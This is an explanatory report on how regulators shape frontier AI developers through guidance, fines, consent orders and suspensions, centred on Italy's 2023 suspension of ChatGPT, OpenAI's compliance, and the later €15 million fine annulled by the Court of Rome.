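# Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement as Ways of Shaping Frontier AI Developers' Behavior

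## What are guidance, enforcement and consent orders, and how might each change a developer's conduct?

Regulators are public bodies that apply a law to the companies it covers. They can publish advice, persuade a company to change a practice, order it to stop one, fine it, or bind it to duties for decades. Since 2023 they have used these tools on makers of large AI models, including frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose systems.

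Most of the experience so far comes from data protection law, which governs how organizations collect and use information about people. Large language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, that include many people's names, biographies and opinions. Privacy regulators therefore had jurisdiction over AI developers before legislatures passed laws on the safety of advanced models, and they already had years of experience with Google, Facebook and other technology companies. Most of the cases come under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, or from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

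### From guidance to model deletion

The mildest tool is guidance, a regulator's published statement of how it reads the law. In its policy statement on deception, for example, the FTC tells businesses that it will treat a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. Such statements bind nobody, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) explains. Guidance is a form of soft law, which also includes codes of practice and recommendations.

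A regulator addresses a recommendation to a named company. In 2009 Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who had no power to issue orders, investigated Facebook and recommended that it limit how much personal information third-party app developers could access. Facebook agreed to make changes.

In negotiated supervision, a regulator with enforcement powers obtains changes or commitments through talks, without reaching a final decision against the company. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023 over the risk assessment for its My AI chatbot. Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the investigation in May 2024 without issuing a final enforcement notice.

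A suspension order requires a company to stop processing data, or stop offering a service, until it meets certain conditions. In the best-known AI case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued one against ChatGPT in March 2023. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) discusses that order alongside several European authorities' actions against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had scraped more than three billion face images. Those actions included fines, which penalize past conduct. France's authority fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022.

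A consent order is a settlement that imposes binding duties. When a court enters it, it is called a consent decree. Consent orders in US privacy cases often last 20 years. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* describes an order of that length in a case about advertising claims for an AI listening service. The duties can be detailed. According to Alston Privacy, one recent FTC order requires an education technology provider to delete data within 90 days, limit what it collects, and get an outside security assessment every two years for ten years.

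The most drastic remedy is algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion, which requires a company to delete models or algorithms it built with unlawfully obtained data. JD Supra counts it among the FTC's more creative remedies. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos.

This ranking is rough because a two-week suspension may cost a company less than a large fine, or far more if its customers leave for a rival. The tools also overlap, since a US order to delete a model is usually one clause of a consent order.

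### What the GDPR lets a regulator do

The GDPR's *General provisions* define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing as almost anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, retrieving and erasing it. So a program that copies a web page about a local councillor has processed personal data. The company that decided why and how to run the program is the "controller" and has most of the legal duties.

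The GDPR requires a legal basis for all processing of personal data. ISW Legal's *Chapter 2 · Principles* lists the six it allows: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. A company must choose one before it starts processing and tell people which it chose. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a developer that trains on web text can hardly get that from millions of strangers. The argument is therefore usually about legitimate interests, which requires the company to show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs those of the people concerned.

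EU institutions are now renegotiating some of this. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a narrower definition of personal data. Member states rejected that definition in the position they agreed in October 2026, but backed clarifications of the legal ground for AI training (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so the old text still applied.

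Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, and Article 58 of the GDPR, in the section *Competence, tasks and powers*, gives them all the same basic powers. They can give advice and investigate, which includes demanding information and inspecting equipment. Their corrective powers include warning a company about processing it intends to start, reprimanding it, ordering it to comply by a set date, and banning processing temporarily or permanently. They can also order a company to erase personal data, and they can impose a fine alone or alongside other measures. The article does not expressly give them the power to delete a model. An erasure order could apply to a model only if the model itself contains personal data, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

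Article 83 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) caps fines at two levels, each a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €10 million or 2% for lapses in duties such as security and risk assessment. It is €20 million or 4% for breaching the basic principles, including processing without a legal basis, and for defying an authority's order. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the cap for the largest developers.

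These are maximums, and actual fines can be much lower. The authority has to weigh the gravity of the violation, whether it was intentional, how much the company cooperated, whether the company obeyed earlier orders, and what it gained. The authority must also consider whether the company followed an approved code of conduct, so soft law can affect the size of a fine.

Under the lead authority rule in Article 56, when a company's processing crosses borders within the EU, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead and is the only one the company deals with for that processing. A company's main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about data and has the power to carry them out. Google and Meta run their European business from Dublin, so their lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission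 (DPC). Authorities in other EU countries can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and they handle purely local cases unless the lead authority takes them over.

A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it within its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, so the Garante could act alone.

### Why the FTC seldom fines a first offense

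Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and doesn't mention privacy or AI. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has applied this general language to data privacy and security for years.

According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the agency can issue a complaint if it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company can fight the charges before an administrative law judge or sign a consent agreement, in which it accepts a final order and gives up judicial review without admitting liability. The FTC normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty, which the FTC has to seek in federal court.

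Oddly, a company generally faces no expensive consequences before it is under an order. If its conduct violates Section 5 but no more specific rule, the FTC must establish the violation in an administrative proceeding and issue a cease-and-desist order before it can seek money, according to the Congressional Research Service. For many years the agency avoided this requirement by asking courts for monetary relief under another section of the FTC Act, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

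Bloomberg Law's *FTC Leverages Its Limited Clout in Facebook Settlement* quotes Joe Simons, then the agency's chair, as saying that "if you're not under order, we can't get civil penalties". Facebook had accepted an order in 2012 over earlier privacy failures, and when the FTC alleged that it had broken the terms, the penalty was $5 billion. By contrast, Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education* describes a breach that affected 10 million students, which the company waited two years to disclose to school districts. The FTC brought three counts under Section 5, but its proposed order contained no financial penalty.

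The FTC can, however, seek penalties for a first offense if the company knowingly broke a formal trade regulation rule, or if it broke certain statutes, such as the one on children's online privacy. It can also do so if the company knew that the agency had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. The agency did not use this last power from 1978 until 2021, according to JD Supra.

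A first consent order thus serves mainly to attach a financial penalty to the next violation, rather than to punish the past one. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* puts that penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each of 10,000 affected users as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $531 million.

### Three ways to change what a company does

A tool can inform a company that wants to comply, make violation costly, or block access to a market.

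Information matters most where the law is vague and the company is willing to comply. Reed and colleagues argue that regulated firms hold back from building safeguards for autonomous AI because they cannot tell whether the safeguards will work or satisfy the regulator. The regulator may not know either. The ICO's AI guidance covers only systems that predate generative AI, and as of July 2026 UK regulators had produced only research papers and consultations on autonomous systems.

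Guidance also affects the consequences of a violation. Regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed the guidance will only have to fix the problem for the future. In practice, this turns a duty that looks absolute into something closer to due diligence. Even a cynical company therefore has a reason to read the guidance, but weak guidance can lower the standard companies are held to.

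The economist Gary Becker gave the cost argument its standard form in 1968. With an allowance for delay, a violation pays when

G > p × S / (1 + r)^t

- G is the company's gain from the violation, over and above what it would have earned lawfully.
- p is the probability that the sanction actually lands, which requires detection, a finding against the company, survival on appeal and collection.
- S is the size of the sanction.
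- r is the annual rate at which the company discounts future money.
- t is the number of years between the gain and the sanction.

A developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum GDPR fine of €400 million at the 4% level. If it sees a one in five chance of paying that maximum in four years, and discounts at 10% a year, the expected cost is about €55 million, and any shortcut worth more than that is profitable. Doubling the probability doubles the expected cost, while halving the delay raises it only to €66 million, which suggests that slow procedure matters less than a low chance of being caught. But a company that thinks the next two years will decide who wins the market may discount much more steeply. At 50% a year and a four-year delay, the expected cost drops to €16 million.

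Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, penalties for most first offenses are close to zero. The sanction, S, also includes legal fees, bad press and the duties in any order that follows.

Companies do not actually solve this inequality, and they rarely know p, but it helps identify which term a given tool changes. It omits a perverse effect that Reed and colleagues describe. A company that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors less can plead ignorance. A higher penalty can therefore make ignorance more attractive.

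Blocking a developer from a market works differently because the loss starts at once, which leaves little delay for the developer to discount. The developer can usually end the loss by doing what the regulator asks. A developer that earns €300 million a year in a country loses about €25 million for each month it is shut out. But if the market is small and compliance is expensive (because it requires retraining a model, for example), the developer may find it cheaper to withdraw, and people everywhere else get the product unchanged.

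### Persuasion with a threat behind it

The most influential account of how a regulator should choose among these tools is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base is persuasion, which regulators use most. Above it, in order, are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's license and permanent loss of the license. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it does cooperate.

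Their reasoning draws on the theory of repeated games. Punishing every lapse is expensive and makes well-meaning companies resentful, while relying on persuasion alone invites other companies to exploit the regulator. On this view, a regulator can avoid both problems by starting with cooperation and answering defiance with harsher measures. Persuasion works in this approach because companies believe the regulator will escalate. Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one, because if a regulator can only close a business, nobody will expect it to do so over a defective privacy notice.

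Article 58 looks much like such a pyramid. The ICO's enforcement policy is similar, in that the regulator uses stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe and gives credit to companies that report themselves. The FTC fits the model badly because it usually can't fine a company that isn't already under an order.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), by Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, raised the objection that matters most for advanced AI. Climbing step by step takes time, and it assumes that the harm done meanwhile is tolerable. Where the risk is catastrophic, the regulator may need to start near the top. The ICO's policy allows for this by reserving its strongest powers for immediate use in serious or high-risk cases. Starting with persuasion therefore seems defensible as a presumption, but the presumption is weaker the worse and less reversible the possible harm. It is stronger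 for a misleading notice, which a company can correct later, than for the release of a model that the company cannot recall once others have downloaded copies.

### Five tests for each case

Regulators like to announce that a company changed its practices, and companies like to announce that they already took the issue seriously. Five questions help to judge what happened in any particular case:

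1. Did the change follow the intervention?
2. Did it match what the regulator asked for, or did the company do something easier?
3. How many countries did it reach?
4. How deep did it go? The shallowest changes affect notices and settings. Deeper ones reach the training data, and the deepest reach the model itself or the decision to release it.
5. Did it last once the regulator's attention moved elsewhere?

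A change can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, a developer might add an opt-out form within weeks, in thirty countries, exactly as the regulator asked, without changing the model.

Timing is also poor evidence of cause. The company may have already planned the change, and the order may have affected only when it was announced. A lawsuit, a large customer or a second regulator may have been pressing for the same thing. Regulators tend to step in when a product is in the news, and the bad publicity that prompted the order could have led the company to change without one. Relying on timing can also miss a regulator's influence, because a company that fears a fine may change before anyone intervenes. Deterrence has worked as intended in that case, even though no intervention came before the change.

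Comparison helps somewhat in showing whether an order caused a change. If a developer changes its product only in the country that issued the order, or if rivals under the same public pressure but no order leave theirs alone, the order probably caused the change. A close match between an unusual demand and what the company then built is also evidence of this. The clearest evidence often comes from the narrowest changes. When a developer changes its product worldwide after one country's order, far more people benefit, but it is much harder to show that the order was the reason.

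## What did Italy's suspension of ChatGPT change?

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in spring 2023 lasted about four weeks. It is probably the best-documented case of a regulator cutting off a large AI service. The Garante published its demands and later described what OpenAI had done about each one. Economists used the interruption to measure what users lost.

### From a data leak to a blocked service

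On 20 March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards may also have been visible to others. OpenAI told the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, that it fixed the bug the same day and emailed everyone who might be affected, including 440 Italians, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which closed the Italian investigation. OpenAI had reported the leak to the Irish authority and assumed that it would pass the news on. But OpenAI did not incorporate its Irish subsidiary until 24 March, so the Irish authority was not yet its lead authority, and the Garante opened its inquiry based on press reports.

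On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order that immediately barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the order's four grounds: OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. These grounds had little to do with the leak, which mainly drew the regulator's attention to how ChatGPT had worked since its launch in November 2022.

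OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Garante had not ordered it to do so, but a chatbot can hardly answer users without processing their data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review*, 2023). The block did not affect the Italian data that OpenAI had already used in training, and people in other countries kept using the same model.

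OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and on 5 April Altman and several colleagues met the Garante's board by video. According to Decode39, the company maintained that it already complied with the law but promised more transparency and better safeguards for children. It then sent two letters and asked the Garante to lift the order. On 8 April the board ratified the emergency order. AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) reported that the board had begun to examine OpenAI's proposals. On 11 April the board gave the company a list of nine measures with deadlines.

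### The nine measures

*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023) lists nine binding measures for OpenAI. To have the suspension lifted, OpenAI had to complete the first seven by 30 April. The other two, an age-verification plan and a media campaign, were due later and were not conditions for lifting it. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

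| What the Garante ordered | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and a help page on training |
| 2. A way for non-users to object to training on their data | 30 April | Added an online form |
| 3. A way to correct false personal data or, if that is impossible, erase it | 30 April | Took requests by email or the same form, and said it was still researching correction |
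| 4. A link to the notice before sign-up, shown also to existing users on their return | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and in a window for existing users |
| 5. A new legal basis for training on users' data: consent or legitimate interests, not contract | 30 April | Chose legitimate interests |
| 6. A way for users to object to training on their chats | 30 April | Linked an opt-out form from its terms, privacy policy and help pages |
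| 7. An age gate that excludes minors by the age they declare | 30 April | Refused under-13s, and admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed parental consent |
| 8. A plan for real age verification | 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| 9. A media campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview, newspaper notices and a web page |

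An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had "addressed or clarified" the regulator's issues, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). That description is fair, because OpenAI delivered less than some of the seven conditions appeared to require. On 12 April the Garante had announced that new users would have to declare themselves over 18 (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT*). OpenAI instead let teenagers in if they ticked a box confirming a parent's permission, and the Garante still lifted the suspension. The Garante may have seen little point in insisting, because OpenAI's terms already allowed teenagers with a parent's permission and the later age-verification plan was supposed to apply the same rule.

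Correction was harder because a language model does not store facts about people in records that an engineer can edit. The Garante had allowed for this by accepting erasure where correction was technically impossible. In November 2023 OpenAI said it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and otherwise kept the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers. Someone who asked for erasure might therefore get a model that no longer mentioned them but still retained what it had learned about them.

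When OpenAI changed its legal basis to legitimate interests, it also took on the duty to offer users an opt-out, because people can object to processing done on that basis.

### Did compliance follow leverage?

The Garante wanted the campaign to run in newspapers and on radio, television and the internet, so that Italians would learn that OpenAI had probably collected their data for training and that they could have it erased. This mattered most for people who had never used ChatGPT and had no reason to read a notice on OpenAI's website.

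On the due date, OpenAI reported that *La Repubblica* had printed an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, in a business supplement. OpenAI had also bought space in that day's *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, put up a web page, and started on a video that it hoped to make with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it in advance. OpenAI then offered to arrange radio and television messages. The Garante replied a month later that the plans fell below expectations, and it refused to lend its logo. In its November 2024 decision, the Garante found that OpenAI had disobeyed the order and attributed €5.68 million of a €15 million fine to this failure.

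OpenAI argued that it had complied, or at worst had misread the order. It said it had had little more than a month, needed to find a budget, and had few staff with experience of public communication. No court has decided who was right, so the finding is the regulator's own view. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision because the case should have gone to Ireland before the Garante ruled on it. The judge did not decide OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, including the one about the campaign. The annulment also cancelled a second order, for a six-month campaign, which OpenAI's appeal had automatically suspended.

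OpenAI met seven conditions in seventeen days while ChatGPT was suspended in Italy. The campaign, which the Garante considered a failure, came after the service had returned. This timing is consistent with the idea that OpenAI complied more carefully while the service was suspended, but it doesn't prove it.

The age-verification plan does not fit this account, because OpenAI delivered it even though it also fell due after the return. On 31 May the company sent the Garante a list of options, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks. The Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's to make. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had picked Yoti, which would check ages from a selfie or an identity document and give OpenAI only the result. This was more than a token measure, since it added a step for new customers. And the age gate,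 a condition for the return, was looser than the one the Garante had described.

OpenAI carried out one of the two measures that came due without the block in place and arguably mishandled the other. Leverage may explain the difference, but so may the nature of the tasks. A software company can buy an age check from a supplier, whereas the campaign needed a national media plan and the agreement of a regulator that was slow to answer letters. The Garante also kept some leverage after 28 April, because it had reserved the right to take urgent action again if OpenAI carried out the measures badly, but it never used that right over the campaign. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and imposed the fine about nine months later.

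The case modestly supports the idea that developers comply when a regulator has leverage over them. It gives regulators a stronger reason to think about the order in which they act. Without giving up much, the Garante could have required an agreed campaign plan before lifting the suspension, and it would have learned within weeks whether OpenAI was willing.

The Garante would find it harder to suspend ChatGPT today because Ireland's data protection authority became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024. As the Tribunale di Roma notes, other national authorities can still take provisional measures when they see an urgent need to protect people, so an emergency suspension remains possible in principle. The Irish authority would mostly handle the follow-up.

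### Which changes can the order take credit for?

OpenAI had already started on several of these changes. It told the Garante that users could opt out of training by contacting support from the day of launch, and through an online form from February 2023. Its lawyers began writing up the case for legitimate interests in January and had a draft by 24 February. The Garante was not persuaded that OpenAI had settled on a legal basis before it began training, noting that the draft came months after launch and that a separate assessment was undated. The order probably made existing tools easier to find and sped up work that was under way.

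On 25 April, OpenAI let ChatGPT users everywhere turn off chat history, which also kept those chats out of training. This was one of the most useful changes that month, but OpenAI's Murati told Reuters that it came from a months-long effort and not from the Italian ban. A company would probably say this whether or not it was true, and the timing doesn't settle the question.

The evidence is much better for the age checks. Before 30 March OpenAI had no way to check ages, and the Garante found that it committed to considering one only after the order of 11 April. OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, and that it was complying voluntarily. It then introduced the Yoti system only for users in Italy, so it was very likely responding to the Garante.

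Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. The Garante had required the objection tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI opened its new form to users across the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied many of its answers to the Garante across Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante's statement that some of the new information also reached people outside Europe. Extending a web form to 26 more countries costs almost nothing, and the same law applied in all of them. Other regulators were also paying attention, and on 13 April the European authorities set up a joint ChatGPT taskforce. The returning-user window and the Yoti checks, which could annoy or deter customers, applied only in Italy.

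The changes were limited, and most concerned notices, forms and age gates. People who objected could keep their data out of future training, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, stayed in service. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl. It also said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works and to answer questions.

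This was mostly the Garante's choice rather than evasion by OpenAI, as none of the nine measures required the company to retrain or delete a model. The Garante had started from the position that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training on people's data, which, taken literally, casts doubt on the model itself. But it settled for a notice, a right to object and a better-chosen legal basis for users' data from then on. It treated false statements about people, one of the four original grounds, similarly. In 2024 the Garante described that problem as far from resolved and sent the file to Ireland.

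The changes OpenAI did make seem to have lasted. When the Garante set the fine in November 2024, nineteen months after the order, it counted the updated notices, sign-up links and age gates in the company's favor.

### What the block cost users

Unlike most fines, a suspension also penalizes the people who use the service. ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023. Software developers were the easiest group to study because many work on GitHub, a site that publicly records the minute when someone adds or changes code.

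Within three weeks of the order, Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated its effect on software developers' output in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. Using data on over 8,000 GitHub users, they compared developers in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after the block. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. They also found that Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and used the anonymity tool Tor more.

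The 50% figure refers only to the drop in the likelihood that a developer published a "release", a finished version of a program that others can install. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the developers in the affected group published one, and the estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points. It appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organization on their profile. The study tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and this was the only one of the eight estimates for the first two days that was statistically significant. With that many tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

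Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and divided people by experience instead of affiliation. It also counted any productive activity, whereas the earlier paper had relied on releases. The new paper no longer found a collapse in output. Experienced developers did about as much as before, though slightly less routine work such as closing simple bug reports. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the two business days after the block, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to errors in ChatGPT's code that they could not easily spot.

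Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. When Italians lost ChatGPT, their productivity fell by 6.4% and their uptake of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. In this study, the tool had improved novices' productivity the most.

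Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different lengths of time studied. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four working days on either side of the order, with the second set just before Easter. A novice who loses access to a chatbot may well write more code in the first few days, if only because they have stopped chatting to it. The harm from being stuck, or from not learning a new language, would show up over weeks. Bonabi and colleagues make a version of this argument, and their window seems right for a suspension that lasted a month. Their estimate still depends on Italian developers otherwise behaving like French and Portuguese ones. Anyone who got round the block with a VPN would make the measured loss smaller than the true one, although Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and think the effect was minor.

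A working paper by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices instead. Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI did 8.7% worse than similar European stocks during the month, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where Bertomeu teaches. It is hard to believe that the block alone cost them that much, since ChatGPT was four months old, the loss was temporary, and staff could still reach it through a VPN. Investors may have feared that Italy would be hostile to AI for years, or something else may have hit the same shares. Bertomeu is more convincing when he complains that the Garante acted without consulting anyone who relied on the service.

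A loss of around 6% for one month, among people unusually likely to use the tool, is acceptable in exchange for better privacy rights across a continent. The loss grows the longer the block lasts and the more people depend on the service, and so does the pressure on the regulator to give way. A regulator is therefore less able to hold out against a developer whose product people can't do without.

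### Replika, DeepSeek and Meta

Before it suspended ChatGPT, the Garante issued a similar order on 2 February 2023 against Luka, the US company behind Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend or partner. The Garante's main concern was that Luka did not check users' ages, although the chatbot produced sexual content and might harm emotionally fragile people. In June the Garante agreed to suspend the order on conditions that included an age gate. But when it fined Luka €5 million in 2025, it found that the age checks were still deficient.

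Luka made one change that went deeper than any of OpenAI's. In the same month as the order, it stopped Replika from engaging in erotic role-play worldwide, which left many users distraught. It restored the feature for existing customers in March. The order may have contributed to the removal, but Luka also had other reasons to worry about sexual content.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded differently from OpenAI. In January 2025 the Garante asked what data its chatbot collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, and the next day the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante had no talks with DeepSeek like those it held with OpenAI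 in April 2023, and the order did not lead to a comparable list of new notices and rights.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, intervened at an earlier stage. On 2 July 2024, a week after a new Meta privacy policy allowed the company to train AI on Brazilians' personal data, the ANPD ordered it to stop, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it did not comply. Meta suspended its generative AI features in Brazil later that month. The ANPD lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users directly, simplify its objection form and open it to non-users, and exclude the data of under-18s for the time being.

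Those terms resemble the Italian ones, but they had more effect on the model. Meta had to notify people and let them object before it trained on their posts, and children's data was left out of training. The Garante intervened after OpenAI had finished training, when a right to object could no longer affect the model that Italians were using. How much a regulator changes a model seems to depend heavily on when in development it acts, perhaps more than on how severe its order is.

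### When does a company comply, and when does it leave?

OpenAI and Meta both withdrew products at first. Withdrawing a product is the quickest way to obey an order and limit legal risk, and it also shows users whom to blame. The withdrawal matters less than whether the company then makes the changes needed to return.

Lost revenue in Italy probably explains little of OpenAI's haste. The company reported worldwide revenue of about $1.03 billion for 2023. If Italy accounted for 2% of that (a guess), a month offline there would have cost about $1.7 million. The bigger danger was that France, Germany and Spain would follow, and without an EU establishment OpenAI could have faced a separate order from each of them. Settling with the Garante on terms it could offer everywhere in Europe was an easy way to reduce that risk. Meta had a more direct reason to settle, as Brazil is one of its largest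 markets.

DeepSeek had less to lose because its chatbot was free, it had no Italian office, and its home market was elsewhere. Satisfying the Garante might also have required it to change where it stored users' data, which is much more work than adding a form. A regulator can do little to a company in that position except make its product harder to get.

These cases suggest that a company complies when the regulator's terms are specific and easy to meet, and when either the market matters to the company or it fears that other countries will copy the order. OpenAI knew which seven steps would let it restore ChatGPT in Italy, and it could take all of them without changing its model. Neither the Garante nor the ANPD required a developer to retrain a finished model before returning. If the Garante had insisted on that in April 2023, OpenAI might well have stayed out of Italy.

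## Have GDPR fines changed how AI developers behave?

In November 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the way it had launched the chatbot. A court annulled the fine sixteen months later, and OpenAI never paid any of it. Ireland's regulator has imposed far larger fines on Google, Meta and TikTok over issues such as advertising, children's accounts and data transfers, but those companies have also paid almost nothing so far.

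### The €15 million fine

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali listed five violations in its decision. OpenAI had reported the March 2023 leak only to the Irish authority. The company could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched the service. Its privacy policy was available only in English, was hard to find, and did not explain that OpenAI trained its models on people's data. It had no way to check users' ages. It also had not properly run the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

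The Garante treated the failures on legal basis, transparency and age checks as one course of conduct, and set €9 million for all of them. The leak added only €320,000, because it affected few Italians and OpenAI fixed it quickly. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, was for the badly handled publicity campaign, although the launch itself had potentially affected everyone in Italy with personal information on the web. This has some logic, since a regulator will struggle to get companies to do anything else if they can ignore its orders at little cost.

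The €15 million fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, or less than six days of revenue. The GDPR's 4% cap would have allowed about €38 million for the most serious violations. The Garante considered OpenAI seriously negligent but found no intent. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. It appealed instead, which suggests that it cared more about the finding than about saving €7.5 million, or that it expected to win.

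OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan for the second publicity campaign, which was to run for six months and start within 45 days of the Garante's approval, but its appeal suspended the order. Suspending the fine required a separate court ruling, which came on 21 March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May.

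There is little evidence that the fine itself changed OpenAI's behavior. OpenAI had already updated its notices, sign-up pages and age gates before the Garante set the amount. The only new action the decision required was the second campaign, which never ran.

Other fines on chatbot developers have been smaller. The Garante fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. It also fined Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, €158,000 over its handling of personal data, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but three years later none had published a final decision about its launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

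### Why the Court of Rome annulled it

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal case in January 2024, when OpenAI had no recognized EU establishment. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish DPC recognized OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment, which made the DPC OpenAI's lead authority.

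The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains an establishment in the EU while a case is pending. The judge turned to a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority, and competence can change until an authority makes a final decision. The Garante made its final decision almost nine months after the DPC took over as lead authority.

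The Garante had anticipated this problem and divided the case. It sent Ireland the violations it considered continuing, such as ChatGPT's false statements about people, and kept those it considered complete, such as the launch without a legal basis. It argued that the EDPB's opinion covered only continuing violations. Because the opinion states that its questions "mainly" concern continuing violations, the judge concluded that it covered other kinds too. The judge also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine each violation before knowing which authority could investigate it. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

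The judge acknowledged that the EDPB's opinion is soft law, so a regulator's guidance about procedure affected the outcome of this case more than any finding about OpenAI's conduct.

Lawyers disagree about who can now decide whether OpenAI broke the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the allegations will pass to the DPC. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the DPC may be unable to punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If that is right, no authority can act on the launch. The article also notes that about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. By the Roman court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all of those investigations by opening an EU office shortly before the authorities decide.

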